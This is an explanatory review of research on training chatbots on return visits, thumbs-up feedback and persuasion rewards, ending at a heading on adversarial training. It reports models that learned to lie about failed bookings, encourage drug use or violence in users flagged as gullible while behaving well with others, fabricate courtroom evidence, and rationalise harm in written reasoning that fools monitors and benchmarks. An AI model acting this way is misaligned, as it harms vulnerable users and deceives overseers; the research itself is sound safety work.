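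The researchers paid participants and scheduled their sessions, so the trial could not measure whether people would have come back on their own. It also tested a style rather than a training method. A company that trained on engagement might arrive at that style, since moderately relationship-seeking versions were both the most appealing and the ones that produced the most attachment. Meta's A/B tests already assign people to either a model trained for engagement or an otherwise identical model without that training, but no trial described here did this and then checked how those people were doing.

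### When does coming back mean that it helped?

The case for training on return visits is that people are decent judges of their own lives. They go back to a good doctor and avoid a bad restaurant. A return visit also takes more time than a thumbs-up, so it may be better evidence that the user found the model valuable. Heavy use is not bad in itself. Fang and colleagues cite research in which intensely involved video game players were better off than lonely players who played more casually.

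Whether the argument works depends on who returns. Suppose a chatbot helps a share h of its users. Those it helped return with probability a, and the rest with probability b. The return rate is then

b + h × (a − b)

If helped users are likelier to return, a is larger than b, and the company can raise the rate by helping more people. Say a is 50% and b is 20%. Raising h from 30% to 60% lifts the return rate from 29% to 38%. If unhelped users are the likelier to return, because their problem is still there, the same improvement lowers the rate from 41% to 32%, and training on returns favours the worse chatbot. (These percentages are invented.)

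Good help plausibly brings users back more often when their work never runs out and they can check the results. A programmer always has another bug to fix, and goes back to the tool that fixed the last one. Good help plausibly reduces return visits when it solves the problem that brought the user to the chatbot. Someone whose job application succeeds has no more letters to write, and someone who makes up with a friend has less to talk to a chatbot about.

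A company can also raise a and b without changing h. Some ways of doing this are harmless, such as responding faster or sending a reminder the user asked for. Another way is to make people miss the chatbot. The British trial is the best evidence for this possibility. Users rated the warmer versions no more helpful, but those versions increased users' wish for AI companionship.

Measuring return visits over a longer period solves only part of the problem. It should penalise tactics that annoy people, and in Chai's experiment, avoiding bad responses did better than prolonging conversations on the 30-day figures. But in the British trial, attachment grew over weeks as the novelty wore off, so a 30-day measure could reward it more than a one-day measure would.

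To tell these cases apart, a company needs an estimate of h that doesn't come from usage. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, argues that companies rarely measure such outcomes and would struggle to turn them into frequent training signals. This is a real difficulty for training but less of an obstacle to testing, since a company could ask a random sample of users a few questions a month later, and their answers would show whether the people who kept coming back were the ones the chatbot had helped.

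## Manipulation aimed at the users who reward it

A company that tracks a chatbot's average rating can miss that it serves most people well but a few very badly. Training could produce such a chatbot if a small group of users rewards harmful answers and the model can identify them. Williams and colleagues tested this with simulated users. They use the term "feedback gaming" for the result, in which the model raises its ratings by influencing the users who rate it instead of serving them better.

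### How the simulation worked

The main experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already safety-trained. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 128,000 opening situations, and no training run used the same one twice. Llama held a short conversation with a simulated user from each opening. Another language model, told what that user wanted, rated each reply from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view.

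In each round, the researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs, and ignored the rest. They trained the model on these labels with the KTO method, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process, much as a company might retrain a live product. They stopped when ratings levelled off and kept the highest-rated version.

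There were four settings. In the first set of runs, every user gave gameable feedback, meaning that harmful replies could earn good ratings.

| Setting | What the user brings | Average rating before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A harmful habit they want permission to continue | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event | 2.9 | 8.3 |
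| Advice on actions | Doubts about whether to do something risky | 8.4 | 9.5 |
| Politics | A question that hints at their own views | 6.8 | 9.6 |

The therapy conversations covered twelve problems, including gambling, drinking, theft and violence. The model learned to encourage whatever the user was tempted to do. It told a chef who had survived a heroin overdose that a small dose would help him cook for a visiting food critic.

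In the booking setting, the booking tool always failed. Only the model could see the error message, which usually included an instruction not to give the user false information. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error, and the model learned three ways to avoid mentioning it. It claimed the booking had gone through, cast doubt on whether the user really wanted to go, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened.

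Users who asked for advice on actions were undecided, unlike those in the therapy conversations. The researchers set up the simulation so that users who took the risky action enjoyed it and then tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. This rewarded the model for persuading them to take it, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. It told a transplant patient that skipping one dose of an anti-rejection drug probably wouldn't matter.

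In the politics setting, the model inferred users' opinions from their wording and agreed with those opinions, however extreme. When one user asked whether violence is sometimes necessary for change, the model praised Stalin.

Some of this behaviour carried over to settings the model had not trained on. The model trained only on advice about actions also lied consistently about failed bookings. Its average rating in the booking setting was 7.7, compared with 2.9 for the starting model.

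### When only 2% of users reward harm

Users in the booking setting can't see a hidden error message, so it's reasonable to assume that all of them are gameable. That assumption is much less plausible for therapy, where many people would prefer honest support to permission. Williams and colleagues therefore mixed gameable users, who rated validation highly, with users who preferred compassionate replies that set boundaries.

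The model also received a short "memory" of each user, listing their age, job, history and character traits. These traits suggested that gameable users depended on the chatbot and were easily convinced by it, while the other users made their own decisions.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and behaved normally with everyone else. In one example, the researchers gave a trained model two profiles of Mateo, a restaurant owner who had shouted at his staff and his wife and wanted to stop. The profiles differed only in his character traits. When the profile described him as open to feedback about his anger, the model praised his honesty and offered to explore the causes. When the profile described him as believing the chatbot was infallible, the model told him to shout more often and said his wife should be more submissive.

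The average ratings show how little of this a company would notice. The last column below is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Rating from gameable users | Rating from other users | Average if 2% are gameable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.3 | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.5 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

Training with 2% gameable users raised the overall average by about 0.39 points, only 0.04 of which came from the gameable users. The rest came from users the model treated properly, who liked its replies slightly more than before. An A/B test would have shown a broad improvement, which would have been correct for 98% of users.

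Judging by the ratings, the targeting also seems to have been incomplete. With gameable users, this model gained 2.2 points, about half the gain of the model trained only on such users. By the researchers' measure of harm, however, the share of gameable users in training made almost no difference to how harmfully the model treated them.

### Why a small minority is enough

Suppose most users give an honest reply an average reward of 0.7 and an exploitative one 0.2, while gameable users give the honest reply 0.3 and the exploitative one 0.9. If the model can tell the two groups apart, training rewards it most for exploiting the gameable users and being honest with everyone else.

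| Policy | Reward from the 98% | Reward from the 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.692 |
| Exploits everyone | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.214 |
| Exploits only gameable users | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.704 |

The first average is 0.98 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3, and the others work the same way. Exploiting everyone lowers the average rating sharply, but exploiting only the gameable users raises it by 0.012 compared with being honest with everyone. If a share s of users is gameable, the advantage is s × (0.9 − 0.3), or 0.6s, which is positive however small the group is.

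A smaller group gives the model fewer examples to learn from. But Williams and colleagues argue that the number of examples matters more than their share of the data, since a language model can learn about Paris even if less than 5% of its training text is about Paris. In a service with 100 million users, 2% of users is two million people.

The calculation assumes that the model can recognise gameable users perfectly. If it can't distinguish them at all, it has to treat everyone alike, and exploitation pays only if

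0.6 × s > 0.5 × (1 − s)

which requires more than about 45% of users to be gameable. This is one reason why paid annotators, about whom a model usually knows nothing, are harder to game than users: training rewards only tricks that work on annotators on average.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. A model with some information about a user gains by exploiting them if the chance that they are gameable is above the same 45%. If only 2% of users are gameable, Bayes' rule implies that a cue would have to be about 41 times as common among gameable users as among the rest to raise the chance that far.

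### How well the model could recognise them

The cue in the main experiment was probably that strong. One gameable user's memory included a note that he saw the therapist's words as absolute truth, even when they conflicted with common sense. A real chatbot's notes on its users are unlikely to be so explicit.

After reviewers raised this concern, Williams and colleagues tried four other cues, with half of the users gameable:

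- The memory showed a liking for red if the user was gameable and for blue if not. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had from traits about gullibility.
- There was no memory, but the two groups' opening messages differed fairly clearly. The model again learned faster.
- There was no memory, and the opening messages differed only subtly. The model struggled to distinguish the groups from one message but did better after a second.
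- The opening messages were identical, so only the user's next message could reveal anything. The model learned the harmful behaviour but often misjudged who was gameable.

A cue therefore doesn't have to relate to vulnerability, as long as it correlates with the feedback. The researchers suggest that describing someone as gullible may even have slowed learning, by making a safety-trained model more careful.

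In the last two versions, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, and so were 20% of those with other users. A model that makes these errors still earns more reward than an honest one when half of the users are gameable, but not when only 2% are. With the invented rewards above, it would average 0.603 in the 2% case, compared with 0.692 for honesty with everyone, so training would favour honesty. Williams and colleagues also expect the error rates to depend on the share of gameable users, but they did not test weak cues with a small minority, so their 2% result applies only to models that have a clear cue.

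Real products might give models similar information about their users. The researchers used the memory partly as a stand-in for what a model could infer from a very long conversation, and months of messages about someone's debts or drinking would reveal a lot. Meta's experiment also found that giving existing models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user made them inappropriately agree more often.

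In security research, a backdoor is hidden behaviour, usually planted by an attacker, that appears only when a model meets a particular cue. Here, ordinary thumbs-up feedback produced the same pattern. Williams and colleagues argue that personalisation gone wrong can be indistinguishable from a backdoor, and that users might train one by accident if they reward harmful replies and the model learns to give such replies only to people with their profile.

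### Safety data and filters

The researchers first tried mixing standard safety examples from two public datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, probably because they looked quite different from the simulated conversations. The model could learn to behave well on the safety examples and still behave badly in the simulated conversations.

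They then used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried five versions of this filter:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a set of written principles
- a five-point harm scale, with a cut-off at 2
- the general instruction, with rejected conversations reused as thumbs-down examples
- the five-point scale combined with that reuse

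Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining two of them did not add up their benefits.

In the booking setting, the judge missed a lot of the deception, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions gave hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. It did catch false confirmations, and the model learned to talk people out of booking instead of writing them. One user wanted a pass for a film festival but wondered whether reading so many subtitles would be tiring. The model trained without a filter invented ticket details, while the model trained with a filter agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested watching a short film or a trailer first, without ever mentioning the error.

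Talking a user out of going is arguably worse than giving them a false confirmation, because they may never suspect anything, whereas a user with a false confirmation finds out on arrival. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compared the problem to whack-a-mole because a subtler form of manipulation can appear if developers remove one form but leave the incentive in place.

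In therapy talk and politics, the judge was much better at recognising harm, but the model still learned to cause it. By the end of training, the filter rejected almost every therapy conversation, and the few that passed were far milder than the model's usual output. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated because users preferred the slightly more indulgent replies among those that passed, and training kept pushing the model in that direction, beyond what the filter would have let through.

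For example, suppose a user wants to start drinking again. A filter might accept both "I can see why you're tempted" and "you've been very hard on yourself lately", but reject "go ahead and have one". If users prefer the second reply to the first, training favours replies that sound more like permission, and the rejected reply goes further in that direction. If this explanation is right, then even after removing every harmful example, developers have to make sure that ratings don't consistently favour the worse of two acceptable replies, which is much harder to check.

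The same judge could have blocked most of the harmful replies in these two settings before users saw them. It would have been less useful for bookings and advice on actions, where it often failed to detect the harm.

At Carroll's talk, someone asked whether a model could identify gameable users so that developers could exclude them from training. Carroll found the idea interesting because the trained model sometimes named the relevant trait in its written reasoning, but the team had not tested the idea. Excluding these users would remove the reward for exploiting them, but the model would also learn nothing from them about how to treat them well.

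### Benchmarks that missed the harm

Williams and colleagues tested their trained models on three public benchmarks. The first measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user hints at an answer. The second measures how much the model's feedback on a poem, argument or solution depends on what the user says about the work. The third measures the share of unfinished sentences for which at least one of 25 completions is toxic. Lower scores are better on all three.

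| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk, with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

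The tests gave some warning about the politics model and the therapy model trained only on gameable users. But the model that targeted 2% of users scored slightly better than the original, and the booking model, which lied about or steered around nearly every failed booking, scored the same as the original. The therapy model trained with safety data had the best scores on two of the three tests, although the safety data had barely reduced its harmful behaviour. A company that added safety data and then ran these tests would have concluded that the problem was solved.

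These tests contain no profiles of gameable users, so they never present the cue that triggers the harm. A reader of Williams and colleagues' summary suggested including each user's memory in the tests. The researchers replied that this would be cheap enough to do regularly and would probably catch some harmful behaviour, but not all of it. The judge that missed the subtler nudging during training would miss it here too. Outside evaluators would have more difficulty, because only the developer has the conversations the model was trained on.

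### Written reasoning that justifies the reward

The researchers asked a therapy model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before answering, although its training had never included written reasoning. They wanted to see whether this would lead the model to notice that its advice was harmful, but it almost never did.

In one comparison, the user was a man recovering from methamphetamine addiction who was afraid he would lose his job because of exhaustion. When his profile described him as willing to examine his addiction, the model reasoned about the danger of relapse and other ways to manage stress. When the profile described him as dependent on the chatbot, the model reasoned that he needed the drug for work and planned to avoid mentioning the harm.

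The model's reasoning nearly always appealed to the user's own good, though in rare cases the stated goal was to control the user. In the most extreme test, according to the profile, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Only one of 20 responses advised against taking it, and in one response the model reasoned that the doctors were wrong.

Williams and colleagues call this *RL-induced motivated reasoning* (RL for reinforcement learning), after the human habit of building a case for a conclusion one already favours. They obtained these striking examples with what they describe as a very extreme prompt, which told the model to keep asking why it had each goal, because milder prompts had produced vague answers. The extreme prompt may have encouraged more elaborate justifications. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces its answer,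 so these texts are weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied the effect more systematically. They trained the same Llama model, this time with written reasoning throughout, to favour a particular behaviour in each of five tasks. In one task, it learned to comply with harmful requests. In the other four, it learned to prefer safe options, risky options, smaller immediate rewards or larger later ones. They then gave it written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

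Over ten rounds of training, the models in all five tasks followed the principles less and less, and in their reasoning they increasingly reinterpreted them to fit what training had rewarded. One model wrote that a racist essay would help society by making people angry enough to fight racism. The effect appeared whether the model had learned to prefer safe or risky options, so it doesn't depend on the learned behaviour being harmful.

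Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored the reasoning on a five-point scale from genuine to motivated. On 46 of 50 sampled examples, its score was within one point of a human author's. In four of the tasks, the prompt asked the model for the correct answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages rationalisation. With a more direct prompt, motivated reasoning usually still increased, but less smoothly. Such reasoning can also mislead automated monitors that read it.

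None of the rewards in this study came from users. The study supports the finding that training can distort a model's justifications, but it does not test whether models learn to target people.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The simulated users' weaknesses were written into their instructions. For example, the rating model was told that gameable users with a spending problem would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend. The scenarios also differed from real use, where booking tools usually work and risks often end badly. The experiments therefore can't show how common feedback gaming is in real products.

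Williams and colleagues accept this. They say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, and that testing with real users would be expensive and could be unethical. Their main defence is the 2% result, which suggests that only a few real users need to resemble the simulated gameable ones. They give several reasons to think some do: some people like validation, many rate a reply before its consequences are clear, users often can't see what a chatbot has done, and a few might reward harmful behaviour on purpose.

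In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, real users also gave more thumbs-ups than usual to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, values or actions. The harmful advice in the simulation was much more extreme, though, so the finding doesn't show that 2% of real users would reward such advice.

The simulated feedback also had unusually little noise, because the thumbs-ups went to the best-rated sixteenth of conversations. Real ratings come from a small, self-selected group of users and often reflect something other than the quality of the response, as when Meta's users reacted with hearts to goodbye messages. With noisier feedback, a model might need far more data to learn which users to target.

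The user's rating also made up nearly all of the reward, whereas commercial systems usually combine it with other scores. In the invented example, a safety scorer that subtracted more than 0.6 from the reward for each exploitative reply would remove the incentive to exploit gameable users, but it would have to detect those replies. GPT-4o-mini often failed to detect the attempts to talk people out of booking.

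The models were small and are now old. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour in Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the result wasn't limited to Llama. An alternative training method gave similar results, but more slowly and less reliably. The researchers expected better training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but their own attempts to train over conversations of up to ten turns were unstable and did not noticeably increase the harm.

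A much stronger model would probably be better at inferring what kind of person it is talking to, and its safety training might be harder to undo. Few researchers, if any, have published a repeat of the experiment with such a model or with real users. The closest follow-up is Howe and Carroll's, which used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

Williams and colleagues note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very dangerous happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user feedback, including Chai's. They suggest that this training could have contributed. But companion apps may also attract more vulnerable users and allow riskier conversations, and a few cases aren't enough to separate these explanations.

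### Were real evaluators misled?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human-preference methods to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs. People with limited time then judged whether the answers and programs were correct.

Training made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Wen and colleagues report that the evaluators' false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task. The trained model's programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. Some were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators had written.

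Williams and colleagues cited these results as support for their simulations. They argued that if training can make a model mislead evaluators it has no information about, misleading users should be at least as easy.

That support now looks weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training setup may explain much of the effect. The three agree that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll also co-led the study that used simulated users.

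Their longer account, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reports that the code for the reading task cut each story so short that, by GPT-4o's assessment, almost nine in ten no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could reward answers for sounding right but had no way to check whether they were correct.

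The critics reran one version of the reading task. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and asked the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose to more than 70% during training, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original experiment. When they truncated the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but still did not fall as the reward rose. The original result therefore seems to have depended on the older model or the prompt as well as on the missing text.

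The critics did not repeat the test with human evaluators, and they examined the programming task only briefly. In that task, the software had cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues reply that such cuts are common in popular training software. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

The evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even if the criticism is right. But the criticism casts doubt on whether ordinary training would have the same effect when the model and its raters have enough information. Chatbot users often lack that information even when the software works as intended, such as when only the model can see that a booking failed.

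## Training on sales, votes and changed opinions

Unlike an approval signal, a persuasion reward doesn't depend on whether the person liked the response. In its simplest form, it is

reward = belief after the conversation − belief before it

where belief might be the person's agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who moves from 40 to 55 produces a reward of 15, even if they found the conversation unpleasant. Someone who enjoyed it and stayed at 40 produces no reward.

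Training on approval favours agreeing with what the user already thinks, as the simulated political conversations showed, whereas a persuasion reward favours moving everyone towards a position that somebody else has chosen.

Accuracy affects this reward only through its effect on the audience. Suppose an honest pitch sells a product to 10% of customers. Adding a false claim raises this to 13% among customers who believe the claim and lowers it to 1% among those who notice that it is false. If a share q of customers notice, the change in sales is

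3(1 − q) − 9q = 3 − 12q percentage points

so training favours the false claim as long as fewer than 25% of customers notice. (These figures are invented.)

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to compete in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign speeches from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each market had 1,024 items for training and 1,024 for testing. El and Zou always instructed the models to stay faithful to their sources.

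For each item, the model wrote two versions. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 readers, who read both versions, wrote down their thoughts, and chose which product to buy, which candidate to vote for or which post to like. Liking a post is closer to an approval signal than to a persuasion reward. The personas came from a dialogue dataset and included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that most personas chose. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict each persona's thoughts. Each trained model then competed against its starting version on the test items, and GPT-4o checked the texts for four kinds of harm. The table shows by how many percentage points each trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, and what share of its texts GPT-4o flagged.

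| | Qwen, before | Qwen, rejection | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, before | Llama, rejection | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales:** extra wins | – | +0.1 | +0.5 | – | +6.3 | +5.9 |
| Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| **Elections:** extra wins | – | +2.4 | +3.0 | – | +4.2 | +4.9 |
| Populism | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
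| Disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| **Social media:** extra wins | – | +5.4 | +7.5 | – | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| Disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Harmful encouragement | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

In the study's social media task, the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% on the same task, although its posts also became more popular.

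The other nine combinations of model and check all got worse, and that consistency is better evidence than most of the individual changes. For example, Llama's 14% relative rise in misrepresentation is only about three more pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Under rejection fine-tuning, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, but its sales barely changed.

El and Zou's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by combining results from different models and training methods. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, whose misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, while the 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism. The vote gain comes from Llama with text feedback, whose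 disinformation rose by 26.2% and populism by 8.5%, while the other two figures come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures all come from one model and method. El and Zou kept the mismatched pairs in the abstract for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML.

The checks for harm were also fairly crude. The disinformation check flagged any number that did not appear in the source. It caught a post that raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80. But it would also flag a true figure from the model's training data, and would miss a false statement without a number. The populism check looked for charged phrases such as "take back". When El and Zou labelled 100 examples by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 88.

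A repeat of the experiment used personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often, and populism rose by an average of 19% and misrepresentation by 18%. But disinformation in the speeches did not change on average, and harmful encouragement in the posts fell by about 6%. The harms therefore depended partly on the simulated audience.

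El and Zou also showed 38 people pairs of pitches for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. People said the trained model's pitch made them more likely to buy in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly its win rate with the simulated customers. This suggests the gain in persuasiveness carries over to people, at least for stated intentions. The comparison provides little evidence about deception, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only about one of the trained model's 49 pitches would have been misleading by GPT-4o's standard. People must mostly have preferred its pitches for other reasons.

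### A simulated juror

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) rewarded models directly for changing beliefs. The models, Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters, played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Another language model played a juror and gave its probability of convicting. The reward was the juror's final probability minus its starting one, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made invented evidence much easier to identify than in an open debate.

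When a sceptical juror started at a 10% probability of conviction, the untrained 4B and 8B models raised it by an average of 49 and 37 percentage points, respectively. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 points, to about 96%. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. Harder audiences led to more fabrication. The 4B model fabricated evidence in 73% of trials when it trained against a neutral juror, and in nearly all trials when it trained against the sceptical one. The trained models also fabricated more when selling a house or giving nutrition advice, although they had not trained on either task.

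The researchers then looked at which tactics were associated with conviction across 8,800 arguments, adjusting for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, invented evidence and pressure on the juror had some of the strongest associations, but so did some honest tactics, including logical argument. The reward gave the model no incentive to use only the honest ones.

The models may not have known that some of their fabricated claims were false. Wei and colleagues asked them whether their own invented claims were true, and the models became worse at recognising the inventions as training went on, especially when asked in the middle of a trial. But ignorance can't be the whole explanation, because in another run the researchers also trained the models to recognise fabrications almost perfectly, and the models still used dishonest and coercive tactics about as often as before.

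*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar result for bargaining. Training an 8-billion-parameter model to get the best deal for itself made it more deceptive, although the reward did not refer to deception and a KL penalty kept the model close to the starting model. As with false booking reports, the penalty does little to prevent a lie the starting model could plausibly have told.

Training on business outcomes does not always clearly increase deception. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a model with a deception rate of 51% before this training showed no clear increase afterwards. The estimates rose by up to eight percentage points, but this could be due to chance. The starting rate was not too high to rise, since moderate training has the most room to change behaviour when the rate is near one half. Lies may have earned little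 more than honesty in this setting, or the training may have been too short, a limitation noted in the paper.

### Real people's political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test with real people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political position, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The experiments covered 19 models and 707 issues, and conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. About 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

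The team built a persuasion reward model by training a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This best-of-N selection did not change the chatbot's own parameters.

Selection raised the average change in opinion by 2.3 points on the 100-point scale for two Llama models. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 percentage points. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points from the same method, possibly because their drafts were too similar for selection to make much difference.

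The researchers also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made the models' claims 4.9 points more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

The models persuaded people mainly by making a lot of factual claims. A prompt that told them to use facts and evidence changed opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told them to be persuasive. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But conversations with more claims tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the most persuasive conversations, the chatbot made 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall. Those conversations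 therefore contained about seven false claims and fifteen true ones, compared with about one false and five true overall.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the false claims were more likely a by-product than what persuaded people. Once they accounted for the total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. They also told the largest Llama model to make up information, and it was, if anything, slightly less persuasive than when told to use facts. This second test is weaker than it sounds, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or half a claim in a conversation with 20 claims.

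The distinction matters less for a training incentive, because a reward that favours more claims also favours false ones once the model has run out of true ones.

### Simulated audiences and human ones

Accuracy fell much less with Hackenburg and colleagues' human participants than with Wei and colleagues' language-model juror, and the difference in audience may be one reason. Wei and colleagues' models learned to write sentences like "I urge you to update your belief", which may work better on a language model trained to follow instructions than on a person. El and Zou point out that real people can use outside knowledge to penalise fabrication, while their simulated customers saw only the two pitches.

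The strength of optimisation also differed. Choosing the best of 12 drafts only selects from what the original model would have written anyway, while 100 steps of reinforcement learning can make a rare tactic routine. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train a model repeatedly on real people's changed opinions, which would expose many people to a model that might be learning to lie to them.

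Simulations are therefore better evidence of which behaviours a persuasion reward can produce than of how often a real product would show them. Other research also gives reason to expect an effect on people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and reports that AI was more persuasive.

### When true claims are enough

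A more persuasive model can also be more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues gave open models of different sizes the same conversational training, and the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, presumably because they knew more facts that supported their case. A persuasion reward is therefore least harmful when the position has plenty of true support and the model can find it. False claims also become less worthwhile when the audience can check them or when the reward accounts for later consequences. In the earlier sales pitch example, suppose nobody notices the false claim before buying. If the reward subtracts returned purchases, the claim stops being worthwhile once more than 23% of the buyers it attracts or keeps return the product, assuming that buyers who got an honest pitch never do.

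A sales product gives some evidence that these conditions help. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial of different site versions, with 14.8 million visitors across 100 live websites. Some visitors saw Javo, a chatbot trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of its training favoured replies that came just before a customer showed an intention to buy, made a booking or gave contact details, over those that came before a customer stalled or left. Other visitors saw a chatbot based on GPT-5.2, with the same interface, product information and filters.

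Among visitors who used the chat, Javo's conversion rate (the share who bought, booked or became a sales lead) was 21.6% higher than GPT-5.2's. Yet auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages, compared with 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. Return rates were about the same as on sites with no chatbot.

Javo's training also included 34,000 examples that taught the model not to invent discounts or product features. Without these examples, Javo scored slightly higher on a simulated sales test (7.13 out of 10 instead of 7.01) but lower on a test of following a shop's policies (58% instead of 73%). Before any sales training, the model scored 65% on the policy test. Training on sales therefore seems to have made the model worse at following policies, as expected, and the added examples more than made up for the drop.

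The results need independent confirmation. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo and reports no study registration or outside statistical review. Some of the figures are also odd. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no chatbot, and 16.9% higher than with GPT-5.2. This implies that adding the GPT-5.2 chatbot cut revenue by about 6%, even though only 8% of visitors used it.

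Accurate claims can also mislead through selection and emphasis, which matters most for advertising. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested chatbots that recommended books, some of them sponsored. The chatbots were instructed to promote the sponsored titles but had no special sales training. They used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the others, and wrote roughly 67 more words about each. They added warnings or reservations 55 percentage points more often to the other books. Fabrication was only 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books, so a filter that removed every false statement would have left most of the slant.

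## Adversarial training, and how harm from the model differs from outside attack

Adversarial training normally means training a system on examples chosen to make it fail. For chatbots, developers usually have jailbreaks in mind, in which an outside attacker gets the model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse by rewording it. But a model trained on user feedback can harm people without anyone attacking it, and "adversarial training" can then mean several different things.

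### Training against an outside attacker

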